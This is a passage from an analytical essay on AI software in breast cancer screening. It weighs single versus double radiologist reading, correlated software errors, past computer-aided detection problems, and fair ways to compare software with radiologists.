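He may be right, but his argument doesn't extend to removing the radiologist. The Córdoba results showed that a programme can have the extra detection and still keep a reader for every image. By waiting for stronger evidence on rule-out, it gives up the time its readers would have saved.

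That time is valuable because more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, according to Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*. But at PRAIM's average of 39 seconds, keeping one reading for the 64% of women with low scores would take the NHS only about 14,500 hours a year, or nine people working full time. At Córdoba's overall rate, those mammograms would include about 740 cancers a year that double reading would find. A single reader would probably find about 400 of them, the same share as the estimated six of Córdoba's 11 missed cancers. Both cancer figures could be much lower, because the NHS mostly uses 2D mammography, and only two of those 11 cancers were in 2D mammograms.

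Another complaint is that no human reader has had to pass such a test. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year will see about 40 cancers, so measuring their sensitivity to within three percentage points would take nearly ten years. Health services let radiologists work on the basis of training and examinations, without requiring proof that they detect a one-in-10,000 finding 99% of the time.

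One reason to treat software differently is that its errors repeat. A weak reader affects a few thousand women a year, and in Europe a second person usually reads the same mammograms. Hundreds of readers also have different weaknesses, so their errors partly balance out across a country. If the NHS used one program everywhere, any type of tumour it failed to recognise could be missed in any of the 2.1 million women screened each year. Software is also much easier to test, since it can read 100,000 stored mammograms without tiring.

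Health services have studied human reading on a large scale. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014), in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, planned a randomised trial in the English programme to test only whether changing the order in which readers view mammograms improves their performance. Sian Taylor-Phillips now co-leads EDITH. Researchers have also planned large trials of new machines. *Accuracy and Effectiveness of Mammography versus Mammography and Tomosynthesis* lists two that compare tomosynthesis with ordinary mammography, one planned for nearly 165,000 women and the other for 80,000, although people would read the images from either method.

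American clinics have adopted mammogram software too early before. They took up an older generation of computer-aided detection after its development in the late 1990s. The National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Intervention for Improving Interpretation of Screening Mammography* links its use to lower diagnostic accuracy, more harm to patients and higher costs. Current software is far better, and MASAI has tested it in a way that nobody tested the older products before clinics adopted them. But the older products were only aids, so a radiologist could overrule them.

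The complaint is fairer when people demand near-perfection of software without measuring how well radiologists do. If radiologists' sensitivity also varies between 73% and 97% across hospitals, the same range for software is no reason to reject it. For rare findings, researchers could show radiologists and the software the same 300 archived images containing the finding, mixed with enough normal ones that the radiologists don't expect disease in every image. If the radiologists miss 30 of the 300 and the software misses 15, failure to prove a miss rate below 1% would be a poor reason to keep the software out.
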